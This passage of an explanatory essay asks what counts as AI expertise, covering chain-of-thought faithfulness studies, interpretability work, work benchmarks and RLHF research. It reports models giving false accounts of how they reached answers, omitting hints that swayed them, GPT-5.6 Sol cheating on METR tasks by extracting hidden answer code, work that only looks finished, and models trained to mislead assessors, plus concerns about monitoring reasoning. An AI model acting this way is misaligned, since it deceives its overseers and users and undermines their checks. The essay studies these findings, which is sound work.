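Suppose a doctor orders a scan and someone asks her to explain. The question could be asking for any of three things:

| Demand | What the doctor must do | An expert who would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Justify the answer | Give good reasons for the scan | Ramanujan, who saw correct solutions without having proofs |
| Report the process | Say what actually led her to order it | A clinician who reacted to a sign she can't name |
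| Teach the skill | Get a student to order the right scans | Croce's chemist, who can't explain discoveries to anyone |

A person can meet one demand without meeting the others. A mathematician's proof justifies her theorem but usually doesn't show how she found it, which may have involved months of wrong guesses. A retired coach may teach a dive that he can no longer do himself.

Socrates mainly asks for a justification. His doctor has to know why the treatment suits the patient, not what went through his own mind when he chose it. The stockings experiment is about people's reports of their own thinking, so it is a weaker objection to Plato than it first seems. Polanyi's point is more of a problem for Plato. The old midwife may have no justification except that her methods have worked before, and it seems wrong to deny that she is an expert at delivering babies.

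### A model that adds one way and explains another

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have found a language model that meets one of these demands while failing another. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. The model uses two paths at once:

1. One path estimates the size of the answer. It treats the sum as 36 plus something near 60 and arrives at about 92.
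2. The other path looks only at the last digits. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.
3. The model combines the two results. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, which is the right answer.

The estimate can be rough. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so any estimate less than 5 away from the true sum is enough to identify it.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Children learn this method at school, but when the researchers traced the model's computation in this conversation, they found the same two paths as before.

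They suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned the explanation from text in which people describe carrying the 1. It learned to add because training adjusted its internal numbers until the sums came out right, which didn't require a description of the method.

The model's reply correctly justifies 95 and could be used to teach a child, but it is a false report of how the model got the answer. The false report doesn't prove that the model can't add. The reply isn't evidence that it can add either, since a model that had read about carrying but couldn't add might give the same reply. The models that defined a rhyme scheme correctly and then misapplied it showed a similar gap between explaining and doing.

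### Do models mention the hints they use?

Many newer models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, but this text can leave out what influenced the answer. In 2025 Anthropic tested models on multiple-choice questions that included a hint, such as a note that an expert favoured one option. If the hint changed a model's answer, an honest account of its reasoning would have to mention the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than the reasoning that mentioned it.

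Young repeated the experiment with 12 models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each of six kinds of hint, all pointing to the same wrong option. He counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that option. This happened 10,276 times, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in about 70% of those cases. The rate ranged from 40% for the worst model to 90% for the best. It also depended on the hint:

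| What the hint told the model | Share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 36% |
| A Stanford professor believed this was the answer | 54% |
| Data attached to the question gave this as the answer | 70% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 78% |
| Someone had got this answer from the key without permission | 79% |

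(The table leaves out the sixth kind of hint, which only changed the order of the options and rarely had any effect.)

The low figure for the professor is worrying for medical use. A chatbot that adopts a referring doctor's diagnosis could list the patient's symptoms as its reasons, and the next doctor would mistake its answer for an independent second opinion.

These percentages are much less exact than they look. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39% of the hints in Anthropic's study and 75% in Young's. Young thinks the difference may be due to his more explicit hints, changes to the model and his broader definition of acknowledgement. When he scored the same answers with another method, which began by searching for telltale words, the figure rose to 95%. Even so, the studies found that models often leave out something that changed their answer.

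In a rougher count based on keywords, the hint appeared in about 88% of the models' reasoning texts but only 29% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 93% of the reasoning texts and none of the answers. A patient who sees only a chatbot's final answer would therefore learn much less about what influenced that answer than someone who can read the reasoning.

### Is leaving something out the same as misreporting it?

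Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that these experiments count incomplete reports as unfaithful. A model does a vast number of calculations in parallel, and a few paragraphs can't include all of them. In some of the models they tested, more than half of the reasoning counted as unfaithful was faithful by other measures. Models also mentioned hints much more often when allowed more computation, up to 90% of the time in some settings.

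Every explanation leaves something out, but if the professor's opinion is the only thing that changed the answer, an explanation that omits it will mislead the reader even if every sentence is accurate. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning even in response to ordinary prompts, where researchers have planted no hints. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues that such unfaithfulness is systematic and compares it to the way people rationalise their choices.

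A more practical defence is that written reasoning can be useful without being a complete report. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, treats it as a scratchpad that helps a model with tasks requiring memory or planning. METR asked whether the text contains enough information for developers to monitor their models, and concluded that it might. This seems most likely when a model can't solve a problem without writing down the steps, because the text must then include them. Models don't need written steps for some other tasks, such as adding 36 and 59, as Claude did, or copying a professor's answer.

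Developers have become less confident that they can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reported that the model's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. The evidence came largely from tests in which the company told the model to avoid detection, so it doesn't show that Astra avoids detection in normal use. But OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading what a model writes.

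Fortune (2026) reports that Astra's design also alarmed several safety experts. Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its calculations through the same layers repeatedly. The experts feared that other companies would take the technique further until nobody could read their models' reasoning, though they weren't necessarily worried about Astra itself. If models' reasoning does become unreadable, assessors who rely on written reasoning today may need another method for later models.

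### Right actions with wrong explanations

The hint experiments compare a model's explanation with what influenced its answer, while Chacón Sartori compares explanations with what happened in the world. He had Claude Opus 4.5 repeatedly change a system and, before each change, explain what was wrong and why the change would help.

In one task, the model tried to speed up programs by changing how a compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, handled them. It could see only a few indirect measurements of what the hardware was doing. In the other, it adjusted the settings for training a small image-recognition program and could see directly how the training was going.

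| Task | Changes that improved the result | Explanations that matched the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs | 72% | 41% |
| Training the image program | 60% | 90% |

For one program, the model recommended a change meant to reduce cache misses (delays while the processor fetches data from slower memory). The program ran about 1% faster, but the rate of cache misses hardly changed, so the speedup must have come from something else. In the training task, the model correctly worked out that a change of method had made the training unstable, but its fix didn't work, and a measure of the program's error rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

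Chacón Sartori argues that the model was trained on decades of good advice about compilers, so it could apply the advice without understanding why it worked in a particular case, and then made up a plausible explanation. He calls such models the "anti-craftsman", because a craftsman has the skill but can't put it into words. The comparison fits the compiler task, although the model's skill there may be less reliable than it appears from the table. When he varied how much of its earlier work the model could see, its average success rate was at most 33%.

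He also concludes that the models' actions aren't properly based on their explanations. The training task doesn't establish this, since a doctor can diagnose an infection correctly, choose an antibiotic because of that diagnosis and still find that it doesn't work. To show that a model's diagnosis made no difference, a researcher would have to change the diagnosis and see whether the model still chose the same remedy. The study also covers only two tasks, and it counts an explanation as right if the expected measurement changed, which could happen by coincidence. It does show that a clear explanation can accompany either a lucky success or a well-understood failure.

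### Looking inside the model

Researchers can sometimes make such a change inside the model. Lindsey and colleagues first build a more readable copy of part of the model, in which individual elements often represent recognisable concepts. They trace which elements influence which others to form a hypothesis about how the model reached its answer. They then test it by suppressing or replacing the corresponding activity in the original model.

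Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised this sentence, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. When researchers replaced the activity inside the model that represented Texas with activity that represented California, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised sentence would have no intermediate step to change, so at least part of the answer came from a procedure that also works for other states. The model used a more direct shortcut alongside this procedure.

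The last-digit path in the addition example works by special cases, using something like a table with one entry for numbers ending in 6 and 9, another for 9 and 9, and so on. The researchers found that the same 6-and-9 entry was active when the model predicted the publication year of a journal article. The volume number was 36, and counting volumes from 1959 gave 1995. When they replaced this entry with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, because 9 plus 9 ends in 8.

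Using special cases isn't a fault in itself. When two numbers are added, there are only 100 possible pairs of last digits, so a table can cover them all. People also memorise the sums of one-digit numbers. But a table of complete answers for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 would need 10,000 entries and still wouldn't include 100 + 7. An assessor who finds a table inside a model therefore has to ask which cases it leaves out.

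The same method has exposed an apparently false report. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude followed the steps it described when finding the square root of 0.64. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. They may have missed it, because the method captures only part of what the model does.

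Medicine provides some evidence too. Lindsey and colleagues told a model about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and a mild headache, and asked which other symptom a doctor should check for. The model suggested disturbed vision. The researchers found activity inside the model representing pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that causes this symptom, though the question never named the condition. When they suppressed this activity, the model suggested loss of appetite instead, which would fit a disorder of the bile system. So the model's suggestion depended on a diagnosis, as a doctor's would.

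This was a textbook case, and other cases were less clear. For a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain, a question that helps distinguish two likely diagnoses. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model chose it for that reason.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that its method for tracing a model's internal steps gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and the published examples are the successes. Anthropic says that analyzing even a prompt of a few dozen words takes hours of human work, so nobody could check a year of medical advice this way. Even a complete view of the model's internal workings wouldn't replace checking its results, because a model can follow a general procedure that is wrong, as phrenologists did.

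Looking inside a model is most useful when two models behave alike for different reasons. Suppose two chatbots keep recommending a scan although the patient insists that her headache is only stress. One has taken her objection into account and found it weak. The other has no internal representation of the objection, so it would keep recommending the scan whatever she said. If researchers can find where a model represents such objections, they may be able to tell the two apart. An easier test would be to give both chatbots a good objection, for example that the patient misread a label and has never taken a blood thinner, and see which one changes its recommendation.

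### Which demand is a fair test?

Failing a person for misreporting how she reached a judgement is unfair, because people often can't observe this and can be sincerely wrong about it even when the judgement is excellent. The same is true of a machine. Claude falsely said it had carried the 1 when adding, but its sum was still correct. Developers still have good reason to want accurate reports when supervising a model, because they need to know when it has cheated on a test, but a model can be good at addition without reporting its method accurately.

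Teaching is a fair test of someone who wants to teach, but a poor test of other experts, as the chemist and the phrenologists showed. It is an even weaker test of a language model, which has read many good lessons and so can give one in a method it doesn't use.

It is fairer to ask a person or a machine for a justification, at least in fields where experts normally have reasons to give. A doctor who recommends brain surgery should be able to say why. The examples of the midwife and Ramanujan suggest an exception for people whose results are well established, and a machine with an equally good record on new cases should get the same exception.

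A machine's justification needs a further check, because a model can generate a plausible one for almost any answer. Someone who knows the subject should judge whether the stated reasons are true and support the advice. The assessor can then alter the case, as in a test of consistency, to see whether the advice depends on those reasons. If the chatbot recommends a scan mainly because the patient takes a blood thinner, removing the drug from the case description should change the advice or produce another good reason for it. If the advice changes only in response to a professor's opinion, it doesn't depend on the stated reasons.

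The same check would be fair to a doctor, but she would recognise the patient after two or three versions, while a chatbot that keeps no memory between conversations can answer hundreds without recognising the patient.

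## Do systems that pass expert tests do expert work?

A chatbot could answer hundreds of altered headache cases correctly, give good reasons each time, and still be a poor adviser in a clinic. Somebody else wrote those cases and decided which facts to include. Anyone who uses a test to predict how a system will do a job assumes that the test's tasks are enough like the job's. They can differ in at least five ways:

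- Test designers choose tasks that they can mark. A written case is easy to mark, but a week of follow-up calls with a worried patient isn't.
- A test question usually contains the facts that matter. In a clinic, someone has to find out that the patient takes a blood thinner.
- A wrong answer in a test harms nobody, and the system doesn't have to deal with the results of its own mistake the next day.
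- The grader may help, by giving hints, allowing another attempt or accepting work that only looks finished.
- An average score hides the worst performance. Two advisers may each be right in 97 of 100 cases, but one errs by ordering needless scans and the other by sending home patients who are bleeding.

Medical students face most of these differences too, which is one reason new doctors work under supervision. Since 2025, several research groups have tested AI systems on tasks closer to real work than an exam.

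### Blind comparisons of professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. The required output might be a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design drawing, and a task takes an expert about seven hours on average.

For 220 of the tasks, other practitioners from the same occupation read the request and the attached files, then ranked unlabelled work by models and a human expert. Some graders could have guessed which was which, because Grok's work occasionally included the model's name. In the first results, graders rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI later reported 84.9% for its GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

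These scores count ties in the model's favour, so a model as good as the experts would score more than 50%. If a fraction t of comparisons were ties and the rest split evenly, it would score (1 + t)/2, or 60% if a fifth were ties. An equally good model would reach GPT-5.5's 84.9% only if about 70% of comparisons were ties. It seems more likely that graders now often prefer GPT-5.5's work to the expert's.

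The score doesn't measure how bad the losses were. When other experts reviewed the comparisons that the earlier GPT-5 had lost, they most often called its work acceptable but weaker. They rated about 29% of it bad or catastrophic, including about 3% catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice that would cause physical harm. GPT-5 lost up to 61% of its comparisons, so as many as one task in 55 may have gone catastrophically wrong. Human experts make dangerous mistakes too, so a fair comparison would need the same figure for them.

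Someone also has to check the work. The researchers estimated how long a task takes if an expert lets the model try once, reviews the result and redoes the task when it isn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, while an expert working alone took 404 minutes, so the model was 90 times as fast. But an expert needed 109 minutes to review the model's work, which was good enough only 39% of the time. If the expert redid the task whenever the work wasn't good enough, the average total time was about 360 minutes, so using the model made the expert only 1.12 times as fast. If 85% of the model's work were good enough and the times stayed the same, the expert would be about 2.3 times as fast.

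GDPval also gives the model most of the context it needs. In one experiment, GPT-5 did worse when the instructions were cut to 42% of their usual length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the attached files. The benchmark excludes tasks that depend on communication between people or on a lot of tacit knowledge, and such tasks make up much of a doctor's day.

Scores on this kind of task don't always rise with each new model. In tests by Artificial Analysis (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on an adapted version of GDPval. That means graders would prefer Astra's work in about 44% of comparisons between the two. Astra took about half as many steps per task, so it may have scored lower because it did less work rather than because it was less able.

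### Good medical answers that didn't reach the patient

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) is a randomised study of whether chatbots help people make medical decisions at home. The researchers asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine themselves in one or two of ten situations written by doctors. In one, a student at the cinema suddenly gets a very severe headache. Participants had to name the conditions they suspected and choose among five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

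The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full written scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition came up.

| Stage | Share of cases, by model |
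|---|---|
| The model named one when given the full scenario | 91% to 99% |
| The model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 66% to 73% |
| The participant named one afterwards | below 34.5% |

Participants with a chatbot were worse at naming a relevant condition than the control group, whose odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high. Even on their own, the models did less well at choosing a course of action, which they got right 56.3% of the time on average. Participants who used them got it right less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

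Some of the loss happened because participants never gave the models the relevant facts. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information, and only 7 of those 16 participants mentioned further symptoms later. Participants also had trouble recognising good suggestions. The models mentioned about two conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions participants went on to name, 39% were relevant, so they were hardly better than the models at identifying relevant conditions.

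The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

A doctor's expertise includes asking about what the patient hasn't mentioned, so the missing facts count against the chatbots. The fault is less clear when a patient ignores good advice, because patients ignore doctors too. The study had no group that exchanged messages with a doctor, so it can't show how much better a doctor would have done.

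Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem. On exam questions about the same conditions, the models sometimes scored above 80% in areas where their users scored below 20%. When the researchers had a language model play the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but its results barely predicted which scenarios real people would find hard. A simulated patient probably describes its symptoms more completely than a frightened person does.

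The models date from 2024, and the participants weren't ill, so they had little reason to press for a better answer. Newer models may be better at asking questions. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, says the model asks targeted questions when the answer could change the outcome. The earlier models lacked this skill, but OpenAI's claim is about work tasks in general, and only another trial with real users could show whether this skill helps patients.

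### Research that runs but doesn't answer the question

In research, nobody knows the right answer in advance, and researchers have to notice when an approach isn't working. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that weren't yet public. An agent is a model that can run programs and search the web over many steps without a person directing each one. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The papers' authors, who had worked on the same questions for months, then graded the results as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

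Both papers failed clearly, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agents did all the engineering. They fixed crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in mainly to repair a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Nine of eleven collaborators had underestimated the agents' engineering ability, expecting them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

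The agents' judgement was much worse. They began with their most ambitious ideas, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and dropped them when the tests failed. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. AI reviewers repeatedly criticised the drafts, often for the same faults human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

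A human researcher with six days might also have failed, but the study didn't test this. Lack of time doesn't explain why both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, though. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, so the choice of model probably wasn't the main cause. Two papers are too few to show how often agents would fail at research in general.

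A cheaper test would be to send AI-written papers to a conference and count the acceptances. Kirgis and colleagues distrust this method because developers can leave out their rejections and because reviewers disagree so much. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second committee would reject about half of the papers the first accepted.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, had far more graders but tested only the first step of research, having an idea. They invited scientists who had written 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate hypotheses that language models had generated from puzzles in the scientists' own papers. 6,749 scientists supplied 25,139 sets of ratings, judging whether each hypothesis was new, feasible and likely to be true,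 and whether they would pursue it.

The models proposed null hypotheses, such as that a treatment has no effect, far less often than people did. This could be a serious problem if they advise on medicine, where the right answer is often that a drug isn't working or that a patient needs no treatment. Models that reason before answering produced hypotheses as varied as the human authors' own, while the others tended to converge on similar ones. Language models used as judges rated most hypotheses moderately high and strongly favoured AI-generated ones for novelty.

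This finding need not conflict with the behaviour of the two research agents. Both set out to find positive effects, gave up after weak experiments, and settled for negative results. A scientist who suspects from the start that an effect is absent can instead design a study large enough to show it.

The ratings partly reflect taste. Scientists preferred familiar, probable hypotheses to new ones, and senior scientists were less willing to pursue any AI-generated hypothesis, whatever its rated quality. Only about one scientist took part for every 18 preprints, so people with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to answer. A hypothesis that every expert dislikes could also still turn out to be true. Encouragingly, a small model trained on the scientists' ratings predicted their preferences up to 27% better than leading models did. Some of the leading models' poor judgement may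 therefore come from a lack of feedback.

### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects, including architectural drawings, animations, 3D models and data analysis. Freelancers had already completed most of them for clients. The projects took the professionals 28.9 hours on average, though half took less than 11.5. Human evaluators compare an AI system's work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, which reports the scores, three evaluators decide each project by majority vote, and they agree about 94% of the time.

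The best system completed 2.5% of the projects at launch in October 2025. In the newest results, from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. With about 240 projects, chance could move the top score by 4 or 5 points either way, so the improvement since launch is real. Some of it probably comes from better tools and larger budgets, since Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project and the first systems only up to $30.

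GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 84.9% of comparisons on GDPval, which draws its tasks from office occupations. It did so in 6.3% of projects on a test of freelance work, which includes a lot of visual design that requires specialist software. In an early analysis of failed freelance projects, evaluators found amateurish quality in about 46% and incomplete work in 36%. Either score alone would give a badly mistaken idea of what GPT-5.5 could do.

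One project required a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied a good-looking picture, but made it with an image generator. The 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A client who looked only at the picture would have thought the job was finished until a builder asked for the model.

The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. It set the judge's standard using older systems' projects, which the judge accepted at the same rate as people did. But the judge accepted 17.9% of the projects by GPT-5.5, a newer system, nearly three times as many as people did. To catch the bathroom picture, a judge has to open the 3D model in design software and inspect it, which current AI systems do poorly. The judge still ranked the systems in roughly the right order, so it may be useful for measuring progress but not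 for deciding whether to pay for the work.

Even these projects are easier than a freelancer's whole job, because they exclude work that involves talking to clients and work whose results take time to appear. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect systems to become more useful in practice as scores on GDPval and the freelance index rise. But they argue that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to show that a system could take over a whole profession.

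### How long a task can a model complete?

METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task it estimates the model would complete half the time. To make the estimate, METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). A task's length is how long a person needs to do it, not how long the model runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

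A horizon of ten hours doesn't mean that an employer can hand over a day's work and expect to get it back finished. Half of such tasks would fail. The horizon for a higher success rate is much shorter, because success usually falls gradually as tasks get longer. A simple curve for the chance of completing a task of length t is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where h is the 50% horizon and b is how steeply success falls. For an imaginary model with h = 10 hours and b = 1, the horizons are:

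| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 7 minutes |
| 99% | 6 minutes |

If success fell more gradually, with b = 0.6, the 80% horizon would be only about an hour. Someone who needs a system to be right 99 times in 100, as a hospital might, therefore learns little from its 50% horizon. The 99% horizon is also much harder to estimate, because it depends on the exact shape of the curve and on rare failures.

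The measure also assumes that the longer a task takes people, the harder it is for the model. This holds fairly well for coding but not for freelance work, where the Center for AI Safety found that success didn't fall as projects got longer. Models quickly finish some coding that would take a person hours, but they can't yet do some tasks that are quick for a musician, such as transcribing a piece of music.

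In June 2026, METR (2026) had an unusual problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

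| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | – |

An invented example shows why the scoring can matter so much. Suppose a model attempts the 20 longest tasks, solves 8 properly, cheats on 6 and fails the other 6. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if those attempts are excluded, and 70% if cheating counts as success. In the first case, the 50% horizon is shorter than these tasks. In the other two, it is longer than any task in the test, so METR would have to guess the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%.

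METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's ability. The lowest may be too low, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it properly. For someone who needs a working program, though, counting cheating as failure seems right. A program that passes its tests because the model found the answers may fail when a customer uses it. METR concluded from other evidence that the model's abilities weren't far beyond those of its best rivals.

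Some of a model's failures are therefore harder than others for the person who ordered the work to notice. GPT-5.5's bathroom picture and some of GPT-5.6 Sol's programs looked finished. The research agents reported their disappointing results openly in their papers, and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in them. An ordinary reader could tell from those papers that the project had not gone well, but would have needed to inspect the 3D model to learn the same about the bathroom.

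### Is the gap closing?

Success in tests has carried over best to self-contained work on a computer, such as writing a document from supplied files or getting an experiment to run. It has carried over poorly where the system has to draw facts out of a person, decide which question to pursue or recognise that its own work isn't good enough. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the difference, since most people could ask a patient whether she takes any medicines but few could fix a cluster of crashing machines.

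For some kinds of work, the gap is closing quickly. The best score on the freelance index rose more than sixfold in under a year. Artificial Analysis also tests models on projects with thousands of files, meant to represent several weeks of office work. GPT-6 Astra scored about 90 Elo points higher than its predecessor on these projects, enough to win about 63% of direct comparisons between the two. The best system passes 45.9% of Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which consists of long professional tasks with checkable results.

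Test results show more clearly whether a system has improved than how often it will fail. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, up from 18.1% for its predecessor. Artificial Analysis ran its own version and got 69%, up from 60%. Both found an improvement, but an employer could conclude from the first result that Astra would fail well over half of its tasks, and from the second that it would fail nearly a third.

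These newer scores don't show whether the gap in medical advice has narrowed, because no patient in those tests leaves out an important detail, such as a blow to the head. Repeating the Oxford trial with a current model would show whether people now make better decisions with a chatbot than without one. Adding a group that messages a doctor instead would show how far the chatbot still falls short of the doctor.

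## Can a wrong answer persuade the people who assess it?

In Plato's *Gorgias*, the speech teacher Gorgias recalls visiting patients with his brother, a doctor. When his brother couldn't persuade a patient to accept medicine or surgery, Gorgias says he did it using only rhetoric. He adds that if an orator and a doctor competed before a city's assembly to be chosen as physician, the orator would win if he wanted to (translation on the classics site Perseids).

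In the text on Perseus, when Socrates asks whom the orator would convince, Gorgias agrees that he means a crowd that doesn't know medicine, and that the orator wouldn't be more convincing than a doctor to people who do. So a speaker who doesn't know a subject can be more convincing than one who does, as long as the audience doesn't know it either. The brother's patients were lucky that a doctor had already decided what Gorgias should persuade them to do, because the same skill could have persuaded them to follow a quack's advice.

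### Training on approval

People who rate a language model's answers are in the crowd's position whenever they can't check them. Let c be the share of answers that are correct, t the share of correct answers the assessors accept, and f the share of wrong answers they accept. Then

approval = c × t + (1 − c) × f.

Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are correct, and its assessors accept 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. They approve 60% of its answers overall. If training makes 65% of the answers correct, approval rises to 66%. Approval also rises to 66% if the chatbot gets no better but the assessors start accepting 52% of its wrong answers, so training on approval rewards both changes equally.

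In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) report what they call the first systematic study of this effect. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training on human ratings.) They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, using automatic scores in place of human ratings. They trained another to write programs and rewarded it for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because their assessors mostly relied on simple tests.

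Then 45 people judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each story question, with the story in front of them, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, scores based on judgements of this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
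| Stories, scores based on general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. The assessors worked at least as hard on the trained models' answers, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the result. Before training, the story model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were consistent, and the made-up evidence in them was more convincing. Training therefore removed the contradictions that a non-expert could have caught by cross-examination. The wrong programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the assessors wrote.

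In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems in the original study's code. The program that scored the story answers was never given the stories. The model was given so little of each story that it couldn't have worked out the answer to about 87% of the questions. Training could therefore do little to make its answers more accurate, though it could still make them sound right. When the critics supplied the full stories and used a newer model, Llama 3.1, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

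They repeated only one of the three set-ups, and without human assessors. Llama 3.1 also didn't reproduce the original pattern when they cut the stories short again, so missing text may not fully explain that pattern. The human judgements still show that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. But neither the model nor its grader had the information needed to find the right answer, so we can infer little about how often ordinary training has this effect.

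Later work supports the general worry, though nobody seems to have repeated the test with human assessors on a current model. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after training on ratings, more than 80% of a model's answers got the top score, a 48% increase. In a simulated marketplace, empty rhetoric, unverified claims and technically true but misleading statements all became more common. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how training can also make models agree with users' mistakes. If raters tend to prefer answers that accept what they already believe, a model trained on their preferences learns to agree with users.

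### Chatbots with fringe sources

A chatbot can become convincingly wrong without retraining. For *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026), Collins, Grote and colleagues made two chatbots from the standard GPT-5.1, one covering gravitational waves and the other covering the fine-structure constant, a number in atomic physics whose value no accepted theory explains. They gave each chatbot ten papers from viXra, a website for alternative physics, and told it to treat them as authoritative. Choosing the papers took about ten hours for each subject.

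Two physicists wrote eleven questions and marked the answers out of ten. Ordinary ChatGPT got between 6 and 10, and the fringe chatbots mostly got between 0 and 2. One question was whether a deeper law explains the fine-structure constant. The physicists answered that nobody knows yet, but one fringe chatbot said yes and listed ten explanations.

These marks measure how wrong the answers were, and the study had no lay readers to test whether anyone would believe them. Collins and colleagues infer that non-specialists would be convinced, because the answers are fluent and the non-physicists on their team couldn't have spotted the errors without help. That is plausible, but a careful reader might have wondered why one number needed ten different explanations, and could have got a different answer by asking an ordinary chatbot.

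Ordinary chatbots did badly when the request itself contained a mistake. Collins and colleagues asked several of them to write up a detection of a black hole colliding with a neutron star of 10 solar masses. Neutron stars can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two of the chatbots noticed.

### More claims than anyone can check

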